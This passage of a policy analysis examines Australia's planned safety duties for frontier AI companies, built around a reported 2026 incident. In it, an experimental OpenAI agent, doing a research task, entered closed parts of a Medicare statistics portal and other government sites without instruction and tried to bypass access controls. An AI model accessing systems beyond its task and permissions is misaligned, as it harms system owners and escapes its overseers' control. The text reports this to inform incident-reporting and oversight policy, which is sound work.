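| July to November 2026 | 4 | The government adds safety duties for frontier AI companies |
| November 2026 to early 2027 | 2 to 4 | Expected wait for a bill, if the July target holds |

The government would therefore take 28 to 30 months to get from its first proposal to a bill. It moved faster as it went on, and the 11 months between the National AI Plan and the November announcement were quick for such a large reversal. But Parliament did not cause the delay, because the government never gave it a bill to consider. Ministers spent most of the time deciding whether they wanted mandatory rules at all, and a power to update standards would not have helped with that decision.

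The same government moved much faster on its social media ban. Albanese announced the ban in September 2024, the same month his ministers proposed the mandatory guardrails. Parliament passed it that November, and the eSafety Commissioner began enforcing it in December 2025, the same month the National AI Plan left the guardrails out. An age limit was much easier to draft than rules for high-risk AI, and the opposition supported it. Still, the ban's quick passage makes it hard to blame the slow progress on AI regulation mainly on the legislative process.

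The early 2027 target is only for bringing a bill to Parliament. If Parliament passed it, the government would still have to set up the regulator, and someone would have to write the first standards before the regulator could penalise a company for ignoring them.

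## The Medicare portal breach and the duty to report incidents

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, in an email to a public inbox. No Australian reporting law appears to have required OpenAI to send it. The six duties announced in November would change this, because one is to notify the government of incidents rapidly.

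### What the model accessed

OpenAI had given the model an ordinary research question about how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model was working as an agent, able to carry out a task over many steps, including visiting websites, without a person directing each one. When it could not find the figure, it entered parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that are closed to the public, though nobody had told it to. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, calls this the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction.

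Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the model was for internal use and lacked the safety measures in OpenAI's public products. A law that covered only models on sale would therefore not have applied to it.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. In its email, OpenAI listed the non-public material as parts of internal program files, some settings and a list of files. The model had also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model read patients' records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in. Albanese was more guarded when he disclosed the breach, limiting his assurance about personal information to what the government believed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI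 agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). By November he was calling the incident "minor" for privacy, but warned that a similar one elsewhere could be more serious.

Accounts conflict on whether the model took login credentials. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but Stanciuc, writing after the company apologised 18 days later, says the model stole them. If Stanciuc is right, OpenAI's first notice was wrong about the credentials. Services Australia, which runs the portal, urgently needed to know about any theft because an intruder can use stolen credentials to get back in.

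OpenAI's agents had also entered other government sites. They took survey totals from the Victorian health department, and system settings and logs from the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, they tried to bypass access controls but seem to have downloaded only public material. OpenAI said it had found no loss of records about individual patients or crimes at any of the four agencies. It later disclosed an incident involving the New South Wales national parks service.

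### When OpenAI found out

In late November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct much of this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach | Days since OpenAI recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 | 0 |
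| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 85 | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, and a report reaches the national cyber security centre | 89 | 34 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know by about this date | 93 | 38 |
| 23 September | Albanese tells the public, at a press conference in New York | 97 | 42 |

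Albanese gave the date of the breach as 18 June. The tabled documents put it between 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Each interval since the breach is therefore a day shorter when counted in Australian time.

Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, because a company cannot report something it does not know about. The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, so on that basis its delay was at least 29 days, not 84. Someone there may have suspected it earlier. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI then began reviewing billions of old training and testing runs, and found the Medicare portal breach during that review.

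Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to the parliamentary committee on AI on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner".

The government was slow as well. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and staff then spent two days checking that the weakness was real. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the response to major incidents. A strict reporting deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened that delay.

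### Which rules would have required a report

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 did not cover this kind of incident. Guardrail 8 deals only with what developers and their customers tell each other, and Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer but the operator of a website that the model happened to visit. The guidance of October 2025 recommended that organisations report serious incidents to regulators or the public, but OpenAI could ignore it without penalty.

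The 2024 guardrails proposal would have required deployers to report incidents to the developer. OpenAI was running its own model, so it would have been reporting to itself. OpenAI might also have had to disclose the training run to the government, if the model was advanced enough. Officials would then have known that the model existed, but not that it had broken into anything.

The Privacy Act 1988 already required an organisation that holds personal information to tell the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gained access to that information without permission and serious harm was likely. As far as anyone has established, the model took no personal information, so this duty did not arise. If the duty had arisen, it would have fallen on Services Australia.

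The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 sets much shorter deadlines. Operators of essential services, such as power companies and large hospitals, must report a cyber incident within 12 hours of learning about it if the impact is significant, and within 72 hours if the impact is less severe. The Act generally excludes assets the federal government owns, so it probably did not cover the portal.

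Both Acts put the duty to report on the victim, which can report a breach only if it knows about it. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. When a model breaks into a system during a training run overseas, its developer may be the only party with a record of what happened, and neither Act required the developer to tell anyone.

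The duty announced in November would fall on the developer. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on coverage in the Guardian, describes it as "rapidly notifying the Australian government of incidents". By any ordinary meaning of "rapidly", 29 days would have been too long. But the government has not defined an incident or said whether the duty would cover a prototype that a company trains overseas and has never sold. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws.

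### What the rapid review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review with the security agencies, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, put reporting first among the subjects for recommendations. Officials were to consider who should report, how serious an incident has to be to require a report, and where the report should go. They were also to examine weaknesses that AI finds in computer systems, even if no model has exploited them.

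Recommendation 3 is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover, among other things, misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents, in which an agent carries out the intrusion, as in the Medicare breach. Recommendation 4 concerns ways to encourage timely reporting, including of near misses, by protecting those who come forward.

On the same day, then, Albanese promised a duty to report and accepted advice to consider one. The two overlap but are not identical:

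| | Duty announced in November | Recommendation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The government plans to legislate | The government has agreed to consider it |
| Who reports | Frontier AI companies | Does not name a group |
| What they report | "Incidents", undefined | AI safety matters, including misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents |
| Deadline | "Rapidly" | A fixed time, with no number |

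The simplest way to reconcile them is to assume that the government has decided to require reports and will use the review's recommendation to work out the details. If so, recommendation 3 could make the duty considerably broader. A model that deceives its developer during a test has misbehaved, but many people would not call that an incident. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

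The government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them, so it is hard to judge how much of the delay the reviewers blamed on OpenAI and how much on the government, or why they chose the word "consider". Services Australia also helped review the incident, even though its own handling of it was at issue. That is another reason to publish the findings, at least with the security details removed.

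### What a reporting rule has to settle

Officials drafting the rule will have to decide what triggers a report, when the time limit for reporting begins, who receives the report, what it contains and who may use it.

The trigger is the hardest of these. If developers had to report all misaligned behaviour, they could send the government thousands of reports about models that cheated on a test and harmed nobody, and officials could miss the few that mattered. If they had to report only serious harm, OpenAI could have argued that a breach exposing no personal information did not qualify. A better trigger would be a model getting into an outside computer system without permission, or trying to. This would cover the Medicare breach and the failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare, but not misbehaviour that stays inside the laboratory, which developers could summarise in a periodic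 report.

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to search their records, because a company that finds nothing never has to report. By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. A less careful company could avoid the expense and embarrassment by not looking. The rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor agents that have internet access, though monitoring can't reveal everything. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the parliamentary committee that the company had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding unauthorised access to Australian government systems. But he could not say whether customers had used its models for that purpose, because of a policy of not retaining some customers' data, according to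 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

The reporting deadline should also run from when the company has good reason to suspect an incident, not from when it finishes investigating. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". A short first notice followed by a fuller report would allow this.

A single government contact point for incident reports, staffed at all hours, would have avoided most of the confusion in September. OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day after Albanese's press conference. One report to the contact point could have alerted all four agencies at once. But the announced duty mentions only the government. If a model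 broke into a private hospital, the hospital would need to know at least as quickly, so the rule should require the developer to tell the victim as well.

Companies should report which systems and data are involved and whether the access is continuing, and they should preserve the evidence. In its email, OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although it explained that a model had exploited it. A form with a checkbox for incidents caused by the company's own model would have been harder to mistake for a routine tip-off. The conflicting accounts of the stolen credentials also suggest that companies should have to correct a report when they learn more.

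Recommendation 4 offers the "Limited Use" protections as a model for confidentiality. Since 2024, when a company volunteers information about a cyber incident to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the government generally cannot use that information to take action against the company, except over a crime. These protections encourage openness, and they suit near misses because nobody has yet come to harm. But if they covered every compulsory report, a developer could shield itself from a penalty by reporting its own negligence. Parliament could protect reports of near misses while letting the proposed regulator use reports of actual intrusions.

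Some temporary secrecy is also sensible, since publishing a weakness before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. The tabled messages show that government staff were also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. A rule should limit how long officials can keep an incident quiet, because avoiding embarrassment is not a security reason for secrecy.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the European Union

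Other jurisdictions have already set deadlines for frontier developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines in days.

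| Place | Deadline | Due date if the clock had started on 12 August | How late OpenAI's notice would have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 27 August | 14 days |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| European Union (code of practice) | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 17 August (5-day limit) | 24 days |

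OpenAI would have missed every one of these deadlines had they applied, but the American laws probably did not cover the breach. California limits "critical safety incidents" mainly to cases that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, plus some in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's definition is similar. A model copying technical files from a statistics website does not clearly meet either definition. The European code mentions cyberattacks, but it would apply only if a regulator decided that this one was serious and that the rules covered an unreleased model.

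If Australia copied California's definition to match a larger market, it could therefore end up with a reporting law that did not cover the breach that prompted it. It could more safely copy New York's deadline and write a broader definition of which incidents must be reported. Large developers will already need staff who can report within 72 hours, so the same deadline in Australia would add little cost. California's longer deadline gives a company time to send a more accurate report, but a two-stage rule does the same without leaving the victim uninformed for two weeks.

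Australia also cannot rely on the reports that developers send to officials in California, New York or Europe, who may have no reason to pass them to the Australian government. The terms of reference for the rapid review mention work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents, which could eventually help.

### OpenAI's apology and its support for mandatory reporting

OpenAI first apologised publicly on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company describes the breach as "a new kind of cyber incident" and accepts that it should have responded better. Kwon repeated the apology in person to the parliamentary committee and promised to notify others "promptly and directly" if the review found more incidents. Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach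 of Australian healthcare system* (2026). The government's November statement was harsher about its earlier conduct, calling the disclosure "inadequate".

OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and Anthropic said the same. Their support makes the duty easier to pass, but they give up little by offering it. They will have to report incidents in New York and Europe anyway, and a legal duty would bind competitors that might otherwise stay quiet. Their support would mean more if they also backed a specific deadline and broad criteria for which incidents must be reported.

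OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026. Its advice could be useful, because OpenAI has more experience than almost anyone of finding such incidents in old records. But the government plans to introduce its bill in early 2027, so a group that OpenAI created could deliver a ready-made proposal just as officials are settling the text.

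### How far the breach changed policy

Albanese announced the mandatory framework in July, before the breach became public, so the breach did not cause the turn away from voluntary rules. It probably did bring safety duties into the framework much sooner, since the November announcement came 48 days after Albanese disclosed the breach. Information Age judges that the incident gave the government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which seems about right. Some of the six duties might have arrived anyway, since Australia could copy California's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks and the EU's requirement that the most capable models be evaluated. The Hugging Face breach in July would also have added to the pressure.

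The breach is most strongly linked to the duty to report. The technical damage at Services Australia was limited, and much of the political damage came from the delay in telling the agency. If OpenAI had telephoned the agency on 12 August, Albanese would still have had to explain how a model got into a government website, but he would have had a much weaker case for making notification compulsory.

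## The remaining duties and the regulator, compared with the 2024 guardrails

Besides reporting incidents and following changing standards, frontier AI companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation and publish their safety frameworks. The government has described each of these four duties in a sentence or so at most and plans more consultation before drafting the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models contains fuller versions of all four, so it is a useful guide to what Australia still has to decide.

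### Security controls through development and deployment

Companies would have to maintain security controls while they develop a model and after they release it. Controls during development matter because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased. The model that entered the Medicare portal was one of these.

"Security" could mean protecting a model from theft or containing the model itself. To prevent theft, a developer limits which staff can copy the model's weights and watches for intruders on its network. Those controls alone would not have prevented the Medicare breach. Containment involves restricting the websites an agent can reach during training, recording what the agent does and making sure someone can stop it. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model misuses the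 internet, Xinhua reported.

The government has not said how strong the controls must be. Under the EU code, each developer names the attackers it intends to withstand, including its own staff and outside thieves who do not work for a government. Australia has also not said when development begins, or whether the duty would cover a model trained overseas and never sold. The announcement refers to companies operating in Australia, which suggests that a company selling one model there would have to secure its other models too.

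### Responsibility for managing serious risks

*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that companies would be responsible for identifying and managing the serious risks of their models. The article's only mistake is its headline, which presents these duties as law.

In practice, a developer would list the dangers, decide which test results would be too dangerous, and then test the model for each danger. It would then add safeguards and delay the release if they did not work. The effect of this duty depends mostly on who sets the limit. If each developer sets its own, one company could release a model that another would hold back, and both could say they had managed the risk.

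Britain has the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies gaps in UK regulation, including the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks and the lack of a power to stop. Australia has not said whether its regulator could block a release.

It has not defined "serious" either. The EU code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also look for other risks. A model that helps employers reject women unfairly would not obviously fall under any of the four.

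### Independent evaluation

Reports of the announcement describe this duty differently. Xinhua wrote that companies would have to "allow" independent evaluation, while White listed third-party evaluation as a requirement in itself. If companies only have to allow it, no evaluation happens until an evaluator asks, and a small public body might never ask about most models. If every new model needs an evaluation, the developer has to find an evaluator and wait for the results.

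An evaluator also needs better access than a customer gets. To learn whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, the evaluator might need a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse, the developer's own test results, and time for thousands of attempts. An evaluator who tried the public product for three days might see it refuse every dangerous request, but that would only be evidence about the safeguards, not about what the model could do if someone got around them.

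The government has not specified how much access the evaluator would get, who would choose and pay the evaluator, whether the results would be public, what would follow from a bad result, or when the evaluation would take place. An evaluation after release can find a danger when millions of people already have the model. Even an evaluation just before release would come too late to prevent harm that a model does during training.

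### Published safety and security frameworks

A safety and security framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. This duty probably adds the least work of the four, because the largest developers already have to publish a framework in California and will have to in New York from January 2027. Australians would learn little from the same document.

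They would gain more if companies had to keep the promises in it. California can fine large developers up to US$1 million for breaking their own frameworks. Australia has not announced a similar rule, although a company that advertised tests it never ran might breach the existing ban on misleading conduct. Punishing broken promises encourages companies to make vague ones, so the law would also need to specify what a framework must contain, such as the test results that would make the developer delay a release, and limit what the developer can leave out as commercially sensitive.

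### What became of the ten guardrails

The table compares the ten mandatory guardrails the government proposed in 2024 with the six duties. "Dropped" means the government has not announced an equivalent, though a bill could still include one.

| 2024 guardrail | Nearest 2026 duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish a safety and security framework | Narrowed; no announced rule on staff training or who is in charge |
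| 2. Risk management | Manage serious model risks | Narrowed to serious risks |
| 3. Protecting systems and data | Maintain security controls | Narrowed; checks on the origin and quality of data dropped |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Independent evaluation; manage serious model risks | Kept, with an outside evaluator added |
| 5. Human control | None | Dropped, unless security controls include a way to stop the model |
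| 6. Telling people about AI | None | Dropped |
| 7. Letting people object | None | Dropped |
| 8. Sharing information with customers and suppliers | Publish a safety and security framework | Mostly dropped |
| 9. Keeping records | None | Dropped as a separate duty, though evaluators will need records |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Independent evaluation | Narrowed; no certificate, and no rule that it must come before release |
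| None | Report incidents to the government | New |
| None | Follow changing standards | New |

The six duties omit most of the 2024 guardrails that would have helped people affected by AI. Under the 2024 proposal, a job applicant rejected by a CV scanner would have learned that software had read the application and would have had a way to complain. None of the six duties provides either. The November list also omits the proposed requirement for developers of the most advanced models to disclose their training runs to the government.

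The change can be read as the government keeping half of its 2024 proposal. Under that proposal, an AI system could be high-risk because of its use or because it was a general-purpose model, and the November duties apply to models whatever people use them for. Mills supports this reading, noting that companies which only use AI are not the main target and remain under consumer, privacy and workplace law. On this reading, the government also separated two categories that the Senate committee wanted in a single law, as iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported.

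The reading is right about high-risk uses but overstates how much remains of the rules for general-purpose models. In 2024 the department proposed to cover all such models, including a small one that a university gives away. The November duties cover only developers of the most advanced models. Under the 2024 proposal, those developers would have had to follow all ten guardrails, including the rules on data and on informing customers. They would now have six duties, which overlap with about half of the guardrails.

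The November duties are narrower than the 2024 guardrails, but in some ways they go further. The 2024 proposal focused on making systems safe before release, whereas the new duties are meant to apply throughout development and include telling the government when something goes wrong. They have more in common with the EU code and California's law than with the guardrails.

Two undefined terms could still change this. If "serious" risks include large-scale discrimination, a frontier developer might have to test how its model treats job applicants, and some protection for high-risk uses would return. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the framework as covering companies "developing and operating" frontier models. The duties could reach a cloud provider or an Australian company that runs someone else's model if operating a model is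 enough, but not if a company has to do both.

### The proposed regulator and the AI Safety Institute

Albanese has promised a "targeted" regulator that would be able to impose significant penalties and would work with the AI Safety Institute, EconoTimes reported. He has not said whether it would be a new agency or part of an existing one, how much money it would have, or whether it could demand documents from companies, inspect their systems or order them to withdraw a model.

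A natural division of work would have the Institute test models and the regulator decide whether a company has broken the law, which would keep scarce technical staff together. But developers currently share information with the Institute voluntarily, partly because it cannot punish them. If the Institute passed everything to a regulator with that power, developers might share as little as possible.

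A legal right of access would largely solve this problem, because the Institute would no longer depend on developers' goodwill for the most important evaluations. It could still keep confidential what developers tell it for general research, unless there was an urgent danger. Britain's experience suggests the legal right is worth having. Its AI Security Institute has far more money than Australia's, yet British MPs list the lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps.

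The regulator will also need some independence from ministers. The Office of AI is responsible for both designing the standards and attracting companies to train AI in Australia. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as "walking a tightrope" between punishing AI companies for poor safety and discouraging their investment. Ministers can reasonably weigh those aims when they write the law, but a regulator that had to weigh them again in each case might be lenient with a company that was about to build a data centre. As one safeguard, the parliamentary committee's final report proposes a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI alongside the regulator, Dynamic Business reported.

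### Penalties and foreign companies

The government has not announced penalty amounts. How it calculates them may matter more than the headline figure. Mills reports that serious and repeated privacy breaches in Australia can carry penalties of up to $50 million. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*, the EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026.

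A limit of 3% of worldwide revenue would allow a fine of up to $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 12 times a fixed limit of $50 million. A $50 million fine might cost such a company less than delaying a major model by a few weeks. A limit based on a percentage of Australian revenue would also be too low, because the harm a model can do does not depend on how many Australians subscribe to it.

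Australian courts have penalised foreign companies before. In 2016 the Federal Court ordered Valve, an American video game company with no office in Australia, to pay $3 million for misleading Australian customers about refunds. Selling to Australians online was enough to bring it under Australian consumer law. A developer that sells subscriptions to Australians would be in much the same position.

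Controlling what a company does outside Australia is harder. In 2024 a Federal Court judge declined to extend an order that would have made the social media company X hide a video of a Sydney stabbing from users worldwide. An order to change how OpenAI trains models in California could raise similar objections. American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so a company with no assets in Australia could ignore an Australian fine, though it would then find it hard to do business there.

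The regulator would have the least power over a foreign laboratory that gives away its model's weights. Such a laboratory may have no Australian customers, staff or income, so it may not be "operating in Australia", even if thousands of Australians download its model. The duties would then apply to companies that sell access to their models and can still monitor how people use them, but not to developers that have given up that ability.

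### Who could evaluate the models

The AI Safety Institute is the most obvious candidate. The Australian Government (2025) listed technical assessments among the Institute's tasks when announcing it. But the Institute is small and new. In July 2026, eight months after the announcement, Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as "recent". According to EconoTimes, the rapid review asked the Institute to consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation, which suggests the reviewers were not sure it had enough.

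Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* reported that the government had pledged $29.9 million to the Institute. ADM+S has collected figures for three similar bodies abroad. The yearly averages below assume that the Australian money covers four years, the usual period in an Australian budget, and that the British money covers three.

| Country | Funding in Australian dollars | Rough average per year |
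|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million | $7.5 million |
| Canada | About $50 million over five years | $10 million |
| Singapore | About $11 million a year | $11 million |
| United Kingdom | About $460 million in the 2025 spending review | $153 million |

On these assumptions, Australia spends somewhat less than Canada and Singapore, and the United Kingdom spends about 20 times as much as Australia. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, $7.5 million would pay for fewer than 40 people and leave nothing for computing. That might be enough to study a few models closely, but not to evaluate every frontier model while advising ministers and other regulators.

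ADM+S also notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, the Institute's whole pledge would last less than half a day. The comparison overstates the funding problem, because testing a model costs far less than building one. It is more relevant to hiring, since a researcher who can find dangerous abilities in a model can probably earn much more at the company that built it.

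Australia could rely on foreign institutes, especially Britain's, and avoid repeating their tests. But those institutes may have promised developers not to share the results, and they answer to other governments. Private evaluators such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research have the skills to test advanced models, but there are few of them and they have mostly depended on developers for access. Large accounting and consulting firms have the staff but less experience testing models for dangerous abilities.

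The regulator could charge each developer a fee, appoint an evaluator from an approved list and receive the report first. This would ease the shortage of money without letting developers choose their own evaluators. Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices already gets most of its money from fees and charges on industry. The fees would not immediately increase the number of evaluators, so the law may have to cover only the most capable models at first.

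### The committee's October letter

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies. In its letter of 12 October, it used the Medicare breach to argue for stronger safeguards. It also wanted an immediate review of the protections on the government's own data.

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. An expert working inside the company might have learned of it then and told the government four weeks before OpenAI did. An outside evaluator running a scheduled test would probably have missed it, because testing one model shows little about earlier training runs. Experts on site can also see whether staff follow the published framework when a launch is close.

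However, people who spend years inside a company can come to see things as their colleagues do, and the company can keep them out of important meetings. Bank supervisors in some countries place staff inside the largest banks and face the same problems. Rotating staff regularly helps, and a legal right to report to the regulator without the company's approval would also help.

Australia would also struggle to insist on such access at a San Francisco laboratory. The committee's advice that security agencies should see new models early was easier to enforce because it was a condition for companies that train models in Australia. The committee's final report also backs conditions on such companies, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. But a company can avoid these conditions by training elsewhere. The rapid review urged the government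 to encourage frontier companies to bring research, training and safety work to Australia. Strict conditions on local training could discourage them from doing so, a problem that duties on every company selling in Australia would avoid.

The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter before publication, and one senator's worry about interference. If ministers did try to soften the advice, they left in its most demanding proposal, to place experts inside companies.

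### Evaluation and audit rules in Europe and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to break their safeguards, but lets them do this themselves. A company that signs the code of practice also agrees to appoint qualified independent evaluators. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and cannot find any.

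Those exceptions are sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company could interpret "similar" broadly. Signing is also voluntary, although a company that refuses must still show regulators that it complies with the Act. Australia's duty would go further by making independent evaluation compulsory, but it could still be weaker in practice without rules on access and timing.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to provide access, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers would fill two of the biggest gaps in the Australian announcement.

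The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit usually checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do, while an evaluation tests what a model can do. An auditor might therefore confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without noticing that the tests were too easy. Evaluations have gaps too, since a developer might have ignored its own rules without the evaluator learning of it, even if the evaluator found a dangerous ability.

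An auditor could check Australia's published frameworks, but the government has announced no audit. It could accept the Illinois audit instead of commissioning its own, which would save money for both sides, but it would have to wait until 2028 and rely on an American state's standards.

### Criminal penalties and "failure to prevent"

The rapid review proposed that agencies study two changes to criminal law. Neither is an announced duty, and no such offence is in force.

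Agencies would consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches, such as hiding test results from the regulator. A company could commit such an offence even if its model never hurt anyone.

The other possibility is an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model. It would apply only if harm occurred and precautions were inadequate. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that no other country had legislated liability on those terms.

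The idea comes from laws on bribery. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company criminally liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Australia has had a similar offence for bribing foreign officials since 2024. Without such laws, prosecutors would struggle to prove that the company was at fault, because its senior managers may not know what its agents do.

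An AI developer is in a comparable position because it benefits from what its model does and is best placed to control it. But bribery is already a crime committed by a person, whereas a model cannot commit a crime. According to 葉, the Australian offence would go further than the British one because it would be based on the model's harmful output rather than an existing crime. The law would then have to define "harmful", because bad medical advice, a racist answer and an attack on a power station are all harmful, but few people would want the police to investigate all three.

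Parliament could limit the offence to conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it deliberately, using definitions that courts already know. Breaking into a hospital's computers would count, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually would not. The Medicare breach would be borderline, because the access was unauthorised but the known harm was slight. Even if it qualified, OpenAI could argue that its precautions were reasonable for an experimental model. Prosecutors could reply that a model without the full safeguards of a public product needed stricter limits on its internet access.

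EconoTimes quoted Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, as saying that the potential harm from AI "could be quite significant", which is a reason to want strong deterrence. But a criminal offence may not deter a company much more than a large civil penalty, because a court cannot imprison a company and would usually fine it. A conviction would still damage the company's reputation and could lose it government contracts.

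A criminal offence could also make companies less willing to report incidents. Australia's existing protections for companies that volunteer information about cyber incidents do not cover crimes. A developer that found a breach in its old records might consult its lawyers before telling the government. Parliament could reduce this risk by letting courts treat prompt reporting as evidence of reasonable steps, or by reserving prosecution for companies that conceal an incident or ignore repeated warnings.

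### Industry and safety researchers

Technology companies have not openly campaigned against the duties, and some want the government to do more. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several leaders from companies such as the accounting software firm Xero and the data analytics firm Qlik called the parliamentary committee's recommendations a solid start, provided the government acts on them. These firms use AI or build products with it, so the frontier duties would cost them little and might make the models they buy safer.

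Frontier developers have more reason to worry about cost and investment. The government has published no estimate of what compliance would cost, so companies cannot yet plan for it. But the duties would apply to every frontier company that operates in Australia, wherever it trains its models, so they give companies little reason to build data centres in Singapore instead. Most of the work would also overlap with what large developers already do for Europe and California. The worry is more convincing if Australia creates its own tests or delays releases while a small group of evaluators works through a queue.

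Safety researchers have focused on the Institute's resources. ADM+S reported strong support for a significantly higher budget among people in the field at the AI Safety Forum. The government could answer that more money would not give the Institute access, and that a modest institute with legal powers may achieve more than a well-funded one without them. That is a good argument for passing the law first, but it does not make the present budget adequate. Once evaluation is compulsory, someone must be able to tell a thorough test from a weak one, and the companies will have many more experts than the regulator.

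Researchers could also reasonably ask Australia to add four items from the British MPs' list that are not among the six duties: whistleblower protection, safety evidence before release, compensation for people harmed, and stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model's weights, which it cannot take back. The government can fairly reply that it has announced only an outline and that a first law should start with what a new regulator can enforce. It would be hard to justify leaving out whistleblower protection on those grounds, because it costs little and would help a small regulator learn what happens inside companies overseas.

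## High-risk uses of AI that the November rules leave to other laws

The duties announced in November fall only on frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models. Employers that screen job applicants with AI, banks that use it to refuse loans and agencies that use it to decide welfare claims would have no new duties. The 2024 proposal would have treated many such decisions as high-risk because of the harm they could do to people. The government now leaves them to general law, which it is reforming piece by piece.

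The protection people get from general law depends on who makes the decision. Banks must follow lending rules, and federal agencies need legal authority for each decision. Insurers have unusual freedom because discrimination law lets them treat people differently by age, sex or disability where reasonable statistics support the difference. Hiring is a useful area to check for gaps in this protection because no regulator approves recruitment software before it is sold.

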